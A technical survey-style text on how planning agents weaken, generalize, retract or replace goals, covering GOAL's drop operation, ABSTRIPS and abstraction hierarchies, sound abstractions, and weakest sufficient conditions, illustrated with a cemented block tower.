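When no acceptable substitute exists, an agent can give up part of its goal. Muriki and colleagues also test this case by removing an object without supplying a replacement, excluding the requirements that depend on it, and scoring the robot on the rest. The planners have to discover for themselves that those requirements no longer apply. The best overall of the three planners lost 14 percentage points in this case, and in some failed runs it kept searching places it had already searched.

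Retracting a conjunct never strengthens a goal, and it usually weakens it more than generalization does:

| Change to the top joint of the cemented tower | Result | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)} | 1 |
| Generalize the atom | {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), on(B,C)} | 2 |
| Retract the atom | {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A)} | 5 |

Each set of states contains the one above it. This holds for any atom, because a goal without the atom makes no demand in its place, while a generalized atom still makes some demand. An agent with one piece of mortar could make the tower goal achievable by retracting two atoms, but it could then stop after cementing a single pair of blocks. (Whether the remaining conjuncts are still worth having on their own is a question about preferences.)

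Removing a whole goal from the agenda is different from weakening it. Suppose the agenda contains the tower goal and a second goal, painted(E). If the agent removes the tower goal, it has no tower goal left, not even a weaker one, and painted(E) is as demanding as before. The weaker-than relation compares one goal with another, so it doesn't apply to a goal that is removed without a replacement.

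Having no goal is different from having the empty goal { }, which every state satisfies. Both lead to the same behaviour, since neither requires any action, but an agent with the empty goal counts as successful from the start. A designer who measures success by the share of current goals achieved would reward an agent for retracting every conjunct of its goal, because a plan with no actions then succeeds.

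It also does not always help to treat the agenda as a single conjunction, so that removing any goal weakens it. As with insertion, the conjunction may be impossible to satisfy even when the agent can achieve each goal in turn.

The kind of retraction an agent performs can depend on how it stores its goals. MIDCA lists the three stable-on atoms separately, so deleting one removes a whole goal. If an agent instead stores the tower as a single conjunction, the same deletion weakens the goal but leaves it on the agenda.

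### Adopting and dropping goals in GOAL

The programming language GOAL gives retraction an exact definition that takes these relations between goals into account. As de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues explain in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, a GOAL agent has a set of beliefs, Σ, and a set of goals, Γ. The beliefs have to be consistent, and Γ has to meet three conditions:

- The agent doesn't already believe that any of its goals is true.
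- Each goal is consistent by itself.
- If γ is a goal and γ entails γ′, then γ′ is also a goal, unless the agent already believes γ′.

(The third condition also leaves out an inconsistent γ′, but a consistent goal has no inconsistent consequences.)

The goal set is therefore closed under unachieved consequences. If an agent adopts the cemented tower while all four blocks are on the table, it also acquires the goals stable-on(A,D), "A is on D and C is on A", and many others. The operation adopt(φ) adds every consequence of φ that the agent doesn't yet believe. The agent can't execute adopt(φ) if φ is inconsistent or already believed.

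The action drop(φ) removes every goal that entails φ. This means it removes φ and all stronger goals in the order from earlier sections, whereas adopting φ also adds the weaker goals. Closure requires drop(φ) to remove the stronger goals, because any that remained would still entail φ, and φ would have to be added back. At the extremes, drop(true) removes all goals, because everything entails "true", and drop(false) removes none, because no consistent goal entails "false".

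To apply this to the tower, a designer has to make the rule linking stable-on to on part of the consequence relation. De Boer and colleagues use plain propositional logic, in which stable-on(A,D) and on(A,D) are unrelated symbols, but they allow for richer systems. Adding the rule to the agent's beliefs isn't enough, because the closure condition depends only on what a goal entails by itself.

With the rule built in, suppose the agent has adopted the cemented tower and has not yet moved a block.

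drop(on(A,D)) removes on(A,D) and every goal that entails it, including stable-on(A,D) and the full tower goal. The strongest remaining conjunction of atoms is {stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}, so the agent's goal no longer requires A to be on D.

drop(stable-on(A,D)) removes stable-on(A,D) and the full tower, but on(A,D) stays because it doesn't entail stable-on(A,D). The strongest remaining conjunction of atoms is {on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}, which is the goal that generalizing the bottom joint would have produced. The agent didn't need a separate generalization operation because this weaker goal was already in Γ.

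An agent with one piece of mortar has to give up two of the tower's three cemented joints, but dropping the two atoms separately isn't enough. After drop(stable-on(A,D)) and drop(stable-on(C,A)), the agent still has the goal of a complete tower with the top joint and at least one of the other two cemented, which needs two pieces of mortar. That goal follows from the original tower, and neither action removes it because it entails neither of the dropped atoms. To remove it, the agent has to drop the disjunction "stable-on(A,D) or stable-on(C,A)", which removes every goal that requires at least one of those joints to be cemented. The strongest conjunction of atoms left is then {on(A,D), on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}.

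Dropping on(A,D) still leaves other goals behind, such as "A is on D or A is on C", because they don't entail on(A,D). These goals are mostly harmless, since the rules of a GOAL program act on the goals they test for and few programmers would write a rule for this one.

GOAL also treats one conjunctive goal differently from several separate goals. An agent can have one goal of being at home and another of being at the movies without having the impossible goal of being at both at once. By default, the agent removes a goal as soon as it believes it has achieved it, so goals achieved separately need not all hold at once. In the tower example, suppose the agent adopts the three stable-on atoms as separate goals and can recover mortar by breaking a joint. It could cement A to D, break that joint, cement C to A, break that joint too, and finally cement B to C, achieving all three goals without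 ever building a tower.

By default, an agent gives up a goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved, a policy de Boer and colleagues call blind commitment. A GOAL agent without enough mortar will therefore keep the tower goal indefinitely unless its programmer has written a rule that drops it.

### Is every change a retraction followed by an insertion?

An agent can change any goal g into any other goal h by retracting g and inserting h. Generalization, sibling replacement and the other transformations would then be unnecessary as basic operations. Cox's group describes the change from the cemented tower to the partly dry one as a retraction followed by an insertion.

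Research on constraint satisfaction has asked a similar question about a neighbouring kind of problem. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values each can take, and constraints that list which combinations of values are allowed. Frank (2016), in *Revisiting dynamic constraint satisfaction for model-based planning*, looks for the smallest set of changes from which all others can be built, and arrives at eight. An agent can add or remove:

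- a variable that has only one value and appears in no constraint;
- a value of a variable that appears in no constraint;
- one allowed combination in an existing constraint;
- a constraint that allows every combination.

Frank calls a change a relaxation if it raises the fraction of assignments that are solutions, a restriction if it lowers that fraction, and neutral otherwise. Of the eight changes, only adding or removing an allowed combination can affect the fraction.

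The joint between A and D can serve as an example. Let it be a variable with the values absent, dry and cemented, and let the goal be a constraint that allows only "cemented". One assignment in three is a solution. Generalizing the goal to on(A,D) takes one elementary change, which is to allow "dry" as well, and the fraction rises to two thirds. Retraction and insertion reach the same constraint in five:

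1. Allow "dry". The fraction is 2/3.
2. Allow "absent". The fraction is 1.
3. Remove the constraint, which now allows everything.
4. Add a new constraint that allows everything.
5. Disallow "absent". The fraction is 2/3 again.

Between steps 3 and 4 the agent has no goal for the joint, so if something interrupts it there, the goal is lost. GOAL has a similar problem. If A is already sitting dry on D, an agent can drop stable-on(A,D) but can't then adopt on(A,D), because it already believes on(A,D).

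Frank's measure is also coarser than the weaker-than relation. Suppose the agent replaces "A is cemented to D" with "A is on D without mortar" by first allowing "dry" and then disallowing "cemented". The fraction goes from 1/3 to 2/3 and back to 1/3, so the whole sequence counts as neutral, as an equivalent replacement would, even though no assignment satisfies both goals.

It can be useful to define an operation even when a smaller set of elementary changes already covers it, as Frank's extension to problems with costs shows. In that extension, an assignment is a solution if its total cost is below a bound B. Raising the bound to B + b has the same effect as multiplying every cost by B/(B + b), so a separate operation for changing the bound is redundant. Frank includes one anyway because rescaling alters every combination in every constraint, which is a "somewhat indiscriminate" way to make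 a simple change. Generalization is worth naming separately for a similar reason. A designer can prove once that generalizing never strengthens a goal, whereas retracting one thing and inserting another may strengthen it.

The more serious loss is the link between the old goal and the new one. Without it, when more mortar becomes available, the agent can't tell that on(A,D) is a fallback. The published definition of generalization has the same problem. If the agent uses the rationale-based monitors of Veloso and colleagues, it may not even notice the mortar, because a plan for a dry joint gives it no reason to watch the mortar supply.

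Some agent designs record links between goals. In Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues' *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), an agent gives each goal a unique identifier and keeps its goals in trees, with each subgoal beneath the goal it helps to achieve. In one example, a digital assistant's user is travelling to Denver. The assistant has to obtain a visa, the application requires an address in the United States, and booking a hotel provides one. If the assistant gives up on the visa, the tree shows that the hotel booking was meant to supply an address. These links connect a goal to its subgoals, so a designer would have to add another kind to connect a goal to the version that replaced it.

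Frank's treatment of waived constraints keeps that connection. The agent can extend a constraint with a new variable, set to either "apply" or "waive", instead of deleting it. For the bottom joint, the extended constraint allows only "cemented" under "apply" and anything under "waive". This takes more elementary changes than deletion, but the original requirement stays in the problem, and the agent can reinstate it by setting one variable.

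## Does a plan for one goal still work for a more general or more specific one?

If an agent replaces its goal with a weaker one and its actions stay the same, its plan for the old goal still works. No other kind of goal change guarantees this. If the designer also simplifies the actions, the agent can end up with a plan it cannot execute.

### Why a weaker goal inherits every plan

A plan solves a problem if the agent can execute every action in order and the final state satisfies the goal. Let π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ be a plan that achieves g from the state s₀, and let h be at least as weak as g, so that Sat(g) ⊆ Sat(h).

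1. The agent can execute π from s₀ whether its goal is g or h, because the actions and their preconditions are the same. Either way, π ends in the same state, sₙ.
2. Since π achieves g, sₙ satisfies g. It also obeys the background theory T, as every state the agent can reach does. So sₙ is in Sat(g).
3. Sat(g) is a subset of Sat(h), so sₙ is in Sat(h), and π achieves h.

Weakening a goal therefore never makes a solvable problem unsolvable or raises the minimum plan cost, whatever costs the designer gives the actions. If a planner proves that h has no plan, it need not look for one for g. For example, if block D is missing and the agent can't build the dry tower, it can't build the cemented one either. When actions have uncertain outcomes, a plan is at least as likely to achieve h as g, because every run that ends in Sat(g) also ends in Sat(h).

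If every plan for a goal g also works for a goal h, then h is at least as weak as g. If it were not, some state would satisfy g but not h. For an agent starting in that state, the empty plan would achieve g but not h.

Step 2 fails if the designer's actions can violate T, as the faulty unstack action described earlier does.

The result is of limited help to the agent that is short of mortar. With one piece, no plan achieves the cemented tower, so there are no plans to carry over to the weaker goal. The plan the agent made when it had three pieces now fails at its fourth action, when the agent is holding C and has no mortar left to cement it, so the agent has to change the plan as well as the goal.

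### Wasted steps, longer searches and stronger goals

A plan that still works may do more than the new goal requires. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, calls an action justified if it contributes, directly or indirectly, to the goal, and a planner can delete any action that isn't. Suppose the agent does have three pieces of mortar and a six-action plan for the cemented tower. If it weakens the goal to {on(A,D)}, only the actions of picking up A and cementing it to D remain justified, and it can delete the other four. If it instead generalizes all three atoms, all six actions remain justified because each cementing action still puts one block on another. The plan therefore still uses three pieces of mortar, though the new goal requires none.

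Searching for a new plan may take longer for the weaker goal than for the original, even though the best plan is no worse. This can't happen to a planner that visits states in a fixed order and checks each one against the goal, because it will reach a state that satisfies the weaker goal no later than one that satisfies the original. But many planners use the goal to direct the search. A planner that works backwards from stable-on(A,D) has one action to consider, cementing A to D. For on(A,D), it also has to consider stacking A dry. With two options at each of the tower's three joints, it has eight combinations to consider, compared with one for the cemented tower. If the agent has no mortar, seven of the eight fail, and the planner may try those seven first. Funkquist and colleagues showed that even checking a single state can be hard when the goal has variables.

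A plan for one goal does not generally work for a stronger one. A plan for the dry tower that stacks every block dry leaves three joints uncemented. To cement them, the agent has to take the tower apart and rebuild it with mortar, which takes ten more actions, or 16 in total, while building the cemented tower from the start takes six. The length of the shortest plan for the weaker goal is still a lower bound on the length of any plan for the stronger one.

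A plan for one sibling may not work for another. Driving truck1 to the depot doesn't get truck2 there. The agent can try replacing truck1 with truck2 throughout the plan, which is certain to work if swapping the two trucks would leave the starting state and the actions unchanged. If truck2 has no fuel, the new plan may fail at its first step. *Plan Abstraction Based on Operator Generalization* (Anderson and Farley, 1988) describes a planner that also adapts old plans. After solving a problem, it replaces each action in the plan with a more general one from an action hierarchy, stores the result, and specializes it for similar tasks.

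### Ignoring preconditions in ABSTRIPS

In planning research, "abstraction" usually means simplifying the whole domain, including its actions. The planner finds an abstract plan in the simplified domain and then refines it, typically by inserting actions to handle the details it ignored. An abstraction can guarantee upward transfer, meaning that every problem with a concrete solution also has an abstract one, downward transfer, meaning that every abstract solution has a concrete refinement, or both.

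ABSTRIPS, which Earl Sacerdoti published in 1974, was the first system to construct such hierarchies automatically, according to *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*. It gives each precondition a number, called its criticality, and first plans with only the most critical preconditions. For example, a robot can normally go through a door only if the door is open. At an abstract level, ABSTRIPS might ignore that condition and plan a route through several rooms. When it later restores the condition, it adds actions to open the doors.

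In ABSTRIPS, a concrete plan also solves the abstract problem, for much the same reason that a plan for a goal also achieves a weaker one. A plan works if each action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and the goal holds at the end. Weakening the goal relaxes the final condition, while ABSTRIPS relaxes the preconditions. The actions keep their effects, so any concrete plan still runs in the abstract domain and passes through the same states. However, an agent can execute a plan for a weakened goal unchanged, whereas an abstract plan may ignore preconditions that apply in the real world.

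Mortar provides an example of an abstract plan that the planner cannot refine. Suppose that the agent has one piece, that it cannot unstack cemented blocks, and that it has adopted the goal MIDCA chose:

{on(A,D), on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}.

The designer has given the precondition "mortar is available" a low criticality, so the planner ignores it at the abstract level and may return this plan:

1. pickup(A)
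2. cement(A,D)
3. pickup(C)
4. stack(C,A)
5. pickup(B)
6. cement(B,C)

The plan achieves the goal in the abstract domain, because a block cemented to D is also on D. In the concrete domain, step 2 uses the only piece of mortar and step 6 needs another. A refinement can insert actions but has to keep the plan's six actions in order, and no action supplies mortar. The plan therefore has no refinement, although stacking A without mortar in step 2 would solve the problem. The planner has to return to the abstract level and search again to find this solution.

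Each of the two lower joints can be dry or cemented, so there are four abstract plans of this length, and only one works. A tower with ten joints, of which only the top one has to be cemented, has 512 such plans, and still only one works. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* traces this trouble to the method's assumption that the ignored preconditions are independent of each other. Where they aren't, ABSTRIPS can make planning slower. Doors often satisfy the assumption, because opening one rarely prevents the robot from opening another, but joints that compete for one piece of mortar violate it.

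### Theorems that increase, decrease or stay constant

Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992), in *A theory of abstraction*, classify abstractions by what happens to provable statements. An abstraction f translates every formula α of a concrete theory into a formula f(α) of an abstract one. There are three classes:

- Theorem-increasing (TI): if α is a theorem of the concrete theory, f(α) is a theorem of the abstract theory.
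- Theorem-decreasing (TD): if f(α) is a theorem of the abstract theory, α is a theorem of the concrete theory.
- Theorem-constant (TC): both conditions hold.

In planning, α can be the statement that some sequence of actions achieves the goal. A TI abstraction then gives upward transfer, and a TD abstraction gives downward transfer. Giunchiglia and Walsh prove that ABSTRIPS is TI, so if the abstract problem has no solution, the planner can give up on the concrete one. An abstract solution can guide the search for a concrete solution but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

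Most of the abstractions they survey are TI. They justify this choice by arguing that a TD abstraction that isn't also TI misses some theorems, so a system guided by it would miss them too. TC abstractions neither lose nor add theorems, but they usually stay too close to the concrete theory to simplify it much. If the concrete theory is undecidable, for instance, so is any theory that a computable TC abstraction produces from it.

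The same scheme covers changes of goal if the actions stay fixed and f changes only the goal in the statement "some plan achieves this goal". Weakening the goal is then TI, strengthening it is TD, and replacing it with an equivalent goal is TC. Replacing it with a sibling goal usually fits none of these classes. Weakening also provides more than TI requires, because the same plan works for both goals. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) points out that upward transfer alone implies no relationship between the concrete plan and the abstract one.

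### Merging bottles and cups

A designer can also simplify a domain by merging several predicates into one, for example by replacing both bottle and cup with container. *Preserving Consistency Across Abstraction Mappings* (Tenenberg, 1987) studies mappings of this kind, which in effect move every predicate in the theory up an inheritance hierarchy at once.

Simple renaming transfers solutions upward, but it can produce a contradiction. Suppose the concrete theory contains the facts that b1 is a bottle and not a cup. If "bottle" and "cup" are both renamed "container", b1 both is and is not a container. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a planner that reasons logically could prove that any goal is achievable.

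The predicate hierarchies described earlier avoid this problem because they keep the old predicates. A designer who adds the predicate container and the axiom "every bottle is a container" still has separate predicates for bottles and cups. Similarly, generalizing the goal stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D) leaves the facts unchanged. If a designer instead merged stable-on and tied-on into on, the facts "B is tied onto C" and "B is not stably on C" would contradict each other.

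Tenenberg's remedy is to discard the statements that distinguish the merged predicates. In Giunchiglia and Walsh's reconstruction, the abstract theory keeps the renamed version of an axiom only if the axiom contains no negated atoms, as with "b1 is a bottle", or if every concrete statement with the same renamed version is provable. For example, if bottles and cups both hold water but only bottles have narrow necks, the abstract theory can include "containers hold water" but not "containers have narrow necks".

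The restricted mapping keeps a consistent theory consistent, but it is no longer TI, since "bottles have narrow necks" is a theorem and its renamed version isn't. It isn't always TD either, because "b1 is a container" and "b1 is a cup" have the same renamed version, but the first doesn't imply the second. The mapping does guarantee a weaker property, that every abstract theorem is the translation of at least one concrete theorem. Working out which axioms to keep can require an unlimited amount of theorem proving.

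*Planning with Abstraction Based on Partial Predicate Mappings* says that Tenenberg's planner has full downward transfer, meaning that every abstract plan has at least one concrete version. This requires a very strict condition on abstract actions, which may leave the planner with few of them. Some condition is necessary because if an agent can uncork bottles but not cups, a plan to uncork "a container" is useless when the only container is a cup. *Constructing predicate mappings for goal-dependent abstraction* (Okubo and Haraguchi, 1998) proposes choosing the predicates to merge separately for each goal. For example, an agent that only has to carry water could merge bottles and cups, but one that has to seal the water in could not.

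Abstractions that don't merge predicates can also produce contradictions. In *The Inevitability of Inconsistent Abstract Spaces*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1993) show that any abstraction meeting very weak conditions, as practically all earlier ones do, turns some consistent set of axioms into an inconsistent one. They argue that a system has to deal with the problem while it runs, because the designer can't rule it out in advance.

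Nils Nilsson gave a blocks-world case in which on(A,C) and on(C,A) both hold in the abstract domain. An agent that ignores "clear" preconditions can produce such a state by stacking A on C, picking up C from underneath A, and stacking C on A. Nilsson thought that contradictory states caused no problems, while Tenenberg objected that nothing then constrains the agent's later actions. Which of them is right depends on the planner. A planner that only looks up atoms in a set, as the planners in earlier sections do, can hold both atoms without deriving anything further from them. One that also draws conclusions from T can derive any statement from the contradiction. Even the simpler planner will accept the impossible goal {on(A,C), on(C,A)} at the abstract level, and then waste time trying to refine a plan for it.

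### Ordered monotonicity

Knoblock's method removes atoms from the whole domain, including the states, the goal and the actions' effects, whereas ABSTRIPS removes only preconditions. Solutions still transfer upward. Knoblock also asks for ordered monotonicity, which requires every refinement of an abstract plan to leave unchanged the atoms that the abstract plan established. He compares this to designing a house, where planning the layout before the electrical outlets is a good idea only if placing the outlets never forces a change to the layout.

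According to *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning* (Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang, 1991), a plan refines an abstract plan only if it solves the more detailed problem, keeps all the abstract actions in their original order, and inserts actions only to serve preconditions left out of the abstract level. Under ordered monotonicity, the inserted actions never add or delete atoms that belong to a higher level.

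A designer can guarantee this for every problem in a domain by putting all the effects of an action on the same level and its preconditions on that level or lower. These rules are often too strict to be useful. In the blocks world, every action changes hand-empty, so the effects of all the actions end up on one level and there is nothing left to abstract.

Knoblock therefore also gives rules for a particular goal. An effect is relevant if it is part of the goal or is a precondition of an action with relevant effects. Each relevant effect has to be at least as high in the hierarchy as the action's other effects and its preconditions. Doors can then be a detail if a robot's goal is to move boxes between rooms, but not if its goal is to close a door. His program ALPINE built hierarchies for problems in four test domains in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds each, and a planner found shorter solutions and searched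 much less with these hierarchies than without abstraction.

Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that a refinement exists, as the mortar example shows. Using up mortar is not a relevant effect, because neither the goal nor any action requires mortar to be absent. The goal-specific rules therefore permit a hierarchy with mortar on the lower level and everything else above it. Because no action makes mortar, the planner has nothing to insert when it refines a plan, so refinement cannot change the abstract atoms. The hierarchy therefore satisfies ordered monotonicity, but the six-step plan above still has no refinement. Knoblock acknowledges this limit and suggests testing hierarchies to find those that often make the planner backtrack.

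Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang named the missing guarantee the downward refinement property in 1991. *The Fast Downward Planning System* describes it as rarely attainable in real planning domains, which is why Bacchus and Yang also analysed planners whose abstract plans can be refined only with some probability p. A planner that picked at random from the 512 abstract plans for the ten-joint tower would have p = 1/512.

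Even inserting actions applies only to some kinds of abstraction. *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* notes that when the abstract domain uses a substantially different vocabulary, abstract actions may not correspond directly to concrete ones. The abstract plan then divides the problem into smaller problems, each of which the planner has to solve from scratch.

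### Abstractions that guarantee a refinement

In 2017, Bita Banihashemi, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance defined a kind of abstraction in which refinement always succeeds. The designer supplies a mapping m, which translates each abstract action into a small program of concrete actions and each abstract predicate into a concrete condition. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, restate the test for such a "sound" abstraction. It has three parts:

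- The abstract description of the starting state must be true of the concrete one once m has translated it.
- After any sequence of translated actions, the abstract preconditions of an action must hold exactly when the agent can run its program.
- The abstract effects must agree with what the program does.

If an abstract plan achieves φ, some translation of the plan achieves m(φ). According to *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), the planner can refine the abstract actions one at a time without backtracking.

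The abstraction that ignores mortar fails this test. After the agent has used its only piece of mortar, the abstract preconditions for cementing B to C can still hold even though the agent cannot carry out the action. A designer can construct a sound abstraction by also leaving out stable-on and using two abstract actions, pickup and attach, where attach(x,y) means "cement x to y if mortar is available, and otherwise stack it dry". The agent can execute attach(x,y) whenever it is holding x and y is clear, and x always ends up on y.

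This abstraction can express the goal of a dry tower but not a cemented one. An agent that generalizes all three atoms of its goal therefore moves to a goal for which refinement is certain to succeed. It doesn't matter which joint gets the mortar, because the weaker goal doesn't mention mortar.

Soundness in this sense does not guarantee full upward transfer. If C starts on top of B, a concrete agent can unstack C and build the dry tower, but the abstract domain has no plan because it has no unstack action. A designer who adds an unstack action has to make sure that the agent can always carry it out, which it can't if cemented blocks can't be unstacked.

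More recent research has tried to automate the construction and checking of sound abstractions, often for generalized planning, which looks for one solution to a family of problems. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (2022) gives conditions for checking an abstraction that a designer has already written. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) computes the abstract domain from the concrete one and a mapping that obeys certain restrictions. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) covers domains with "baggable" types, which are roughly types whose interchangeable objects a planner can count instead of naming. For example, an abstraction that counts pieces of mortar would preserve the number of joints the agent can still cement.

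Language models can propose abstractions without these restrictions, but they don't provide the guarantee. Banihashemi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to write abstract domains for a stated purpose. It made almost no errors when it only had to drop parameters, such as the view from a hotel room, but made more when it had to merge alternative actions, such as booking a hotel and booking a private flat, or combine a sequence of actions into one. The researchers checked the results with planning software and human experts, but did not formally verify that the abstractions were sound. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but an abstract domain without syntax or planning errors can still be unsound.

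*Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker standard for model-generated abstractions. It proves that any solution to a sound abstraction translates into a solution to the concrete problem, then defines an abstraction as approximately sound if it is sound for a given finite set of problems. The guarantee covers only those problems. For example, if every problem in the set has four blocks and three pieces of mortar, the agent never runs out of mortar, because a tower of four blocks has only three joints. An abstraction that ignores mortar is therefore sound for the whole set, but its plans can fail if another agent takes two of the pieces.

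## Does a weakened goal still serve the purpose of the original?

An agent can achieve a weakened goal without serving the purpose of the original. Planning problems rarely include that purpose. Cox (2020) points out in *The Problem with Problems* that an agent stacking one block on another in the usual blocks-world exercise "has no reason why this goal state is valued". Cox contrasts this with building a house of blocks, where a pyramid goes on top to keep the rain out. If the pyramid is missing, an agent that knows why it was needed can look for something else that sheds water. An agent that knows only the goal can find a similar block, but it can't tell whether the roof would leak.

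### Purpose as a further condition

The purpose of a goal is a further condition, P, that achieving the goal was meant to help bring about. A goal seldom brings about its purpose alone. A roof keeps a house dry only if the walls are sound, for example. Let K stand for the other conditions that the agent expects to hold (C would be the natural letter, but C is already a block). Goal g serves P if the background theory T, the conditions K and the goal together entail P:

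T, K, g ⊨ P.

In other words, every state that satisfies both g and K also satisfies P. The goal must be consistent with K, because a contradiction entails everything. K must not entail P on its own, or the agent would not need g.

A purpose often lies in the future, as when someone cements a joint so that it will survive a knock. T then has to include causal rules, and Sat(g) contains whole histories instead of single states, but the definition stays the same. Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, make the causal link explicit. A causal complex for an effect contains everything that has to happen or hold for the effect to occur. One goal is a subgoal of another only if the agent believes that the first belongs to a causal complex for the second. K is then the rest of that complex. (The printed axiom puts the higher goal in the complex instead of the subgoal,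 but the sentence that introduces it states the relation correctly.)

The agent's belief can be false. For example, an agent that thinks dry joints survive knocks will adopt on(A,D) for that purpose, and the tower will fall. Hobbs and Gordon also treat the step from a goal to a subgoal as a default that can fail, because an agent can usually reach the same end in several ways. A purpose can therefore be a reason to adopt g even when other goals would also serve it.

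### How far a goal can safely weaken

Suppose the agent replaces g with h. The new goal serves P if T, K and h entail P. By the deduction theorem, which allows a premise to become the "if" part of the conclusion, this holds exactly when T and h entail "K implies P". So h serves P when

Sat(h) ⊆ Sat(K → P),

that is, when h is at least as strong as "K implies P".

The original goal g passes this test, and so does any strengthening of g that is consistent with K, because the states that satisfy it are a subset of Sat(g). A weakening of g passes if and only if it is at least as strong as "K implies P".

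Suppose an agent has the goal stable-on(A,D), which requires A to be cemented to D, and D is on the table. If the purpose is for the top of A to be two blocks above the table, the agent can safely weaken the goal to on(A,D), because A is just as high without cement. If the purpose is for A to stay in place when someone knocks the tower, on(A,D) is too weak, because it allows a dry joint, which would fail. An agent with both purposes can weaken the goal only as far as both allow, so it needs to keep the cement.

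Whether a weakened goal still serves the purpose P depends on the conditions K as well as on P. Suppose A has to be on D tomorrow morning. If K includes "nobody will touch the tower tonight", on(A,D) is enough, while the cemented joint is enough even if somebody knocks the tower. In general, a stronger goal serves P under every set of conditions that a weaker one does, and often under more. So even if a weakened goal serves P under K, it may fail where the original would have succeeded if K turns out to be wrong.

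The four-block tower illustrates the bound. Suppose the purpose is to build the tower, and another agent will put B on C, so K is `on(B,C)`. The first agent's goal is to cement the other two joints.

| Goal | States that satisfy it | Those in which B is on C | Those that are also four blocks high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A)} | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| {on(A,D), on(C,A)} | 20 | 8 | 8 |
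| {on(A,D)} | 74 | 20 | 16 |
| "K implies P" | 335 | 48 | 48 |

Generalizing both atoms is safe, but also dropping on(C,A) is not, because the blocks form two separate piles in 4 of the 20 remaining states.

The bound in the last row is a useful test but a bad goal. With all four blocks on the table, B is not on C, so "if B is on C, the tower is four blocks high" is already true and the agent has nothing to do. It could also keep the bound true by stopping the other agent from placing B. In 287 of the 335 states, the bound holds only because K is false. An agent therefore needs a goal that is consistent with K and a plan that leaves K true.

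A strengthening has to be consistent with K for the same reason. If the agent adds clear(C) to its original goal, the new goal rules out B being on C and trivially passes the entailment test, but the tower may end up only three blocks high.

The bound is also awkward to write down. Bienvenu, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko describe the same difficulty in abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. If hypotheses can take any form, there is always a single weakest one, the disjunction of all of them, but it is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore usually restrict hypotheses to conjunctions, and the weakest are then those from which no conjunct can be dropped. If goals are restricted in the same way and use only "on" atoms, the tower has six weakest safe goals, one for each order of stacking A, D and the pair B-on-C.

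These results all depend on strict entailment, but many goals only make their purpose likely. Winikoff (2019), in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, discusses a robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication. For simplicity he assumes that a reminder guarantees compliance, though he says this assumption is too strong. If reminders only raise the chance of compliance, strengthening the goal can make its purpose less likely to be achieved. "Remind the person at three in the morning" is a stronger goal than "remind the person", but is probably less effective.

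### Weakest sufficient conditions

"K implies P" may contain terms that the agent can't plan for, such as "survives a knock", so the agent needs the weakest safe goal in its own vocabulary, known as the weakest sufficient condition. A sufficient condition for P under a theory is any formula in the chosen vocabulary that entails P given the theory. The weakest sufficient condition is one that every other sufficient condition entails. Fangzhen Lin defined this notion for propositional logic in 2000, and *Computing Strongest Necessary and Weakest Sufficient Conditions of First-Order Formulas* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 2001) extended it to first-order logic.

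To compute it, Doherty and colleagues write "the theory implies P", put "for all" in front of every symbol outside the vocabulary, and then eliminate those symbols. Suppose that the joint between A and D survives a knock if it is cemented, and also if it is tied with string. Let s stand for stable-on(A,D), t for tied-on(A,D) and r for "the joint survives a knock". If the agent can plan for s and t but not for r, the formula is

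∀r [((s → r) ∧ (t → r)) → r].

The part in brackets is true when r is true and reduces to s ∨ t when r is false. The formula has to hold in both cases, so the weakest sufficient condition is s ∨ t, "A is cemented or tied to D". An agent without mortar can safely use string. If its vocabulary contains only "on", the same calculation gives "false", so no achievable goal in that vocabulary guarantees the purpose.

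Generalization computes the strongest necessary condition of a goal g, which is the strongest formula in a given vocabulary that g entails. For stable-on(A,D), if "on" is the only predicate available, this condition is on(A,D), the same goal that generalization returns. The weakened goal keeps as much of the original's content as the vocabulary allows, but this does not guarantee that achieving it serves the original purpose.

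Doherty and colleagues use strongest necessary conditions to rephrase queries. In their example, an agent wants to search a database for people who are "high" and "silny" (Polish for "strong"), but the database agent doesn't know the word "silny". Since everyone who is silny is also sound, the agent asks for people who are high and sound. A looser query suits a search because the agent can discard the extra answers afterwards. If an agent builds a tower to a looser goal, it gets only one tower, which may not meet the original goal.

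These conditions can be hard to compute. Even in propositional logic, the answer can be exponentially longer than the input, although for a restricted class of formulas its length grows at most quadratically. In first-order logic, the answer may not be expressible as a first-order formula. A designer would do better to work out the safe range in advance than to leave the calculation until the agent runs out of a material such as mortar.

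### When the battlefield moves

Cox's group gives an example in which weakening a goal does not help. An agent aims to secure a town centre, but the battlefield shifts to an adjacent location, so a correct plan for securing the centre is no longer useful. The group recommends altering the goal minimally, but this does not determine which small change to make.

Suppose the purpose is for friendly forces to hold the ground where the fighting is, and the fighting has moved from the centre to a bridge. The goal secured(centre) served that purpose under the old conditions, but under the new ones, K′, secured(bridge) serves it and secured(centre) doesn't. Neither goal is weaker than the other, since troops can hold either place without holding the other.

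No weakening of secured(centre) can serve the purpose under K′. If a weaker goal h did, every state that satisfied h and K′ would satisfy P. These include every state that satisfies secured(centre) and K′, so the original goal would also serve P, which it does not. Strengthening can work, since {secured(centre), secured(bridge)} serves the purpose, but the troops would spend effort on ground that no longer matters.

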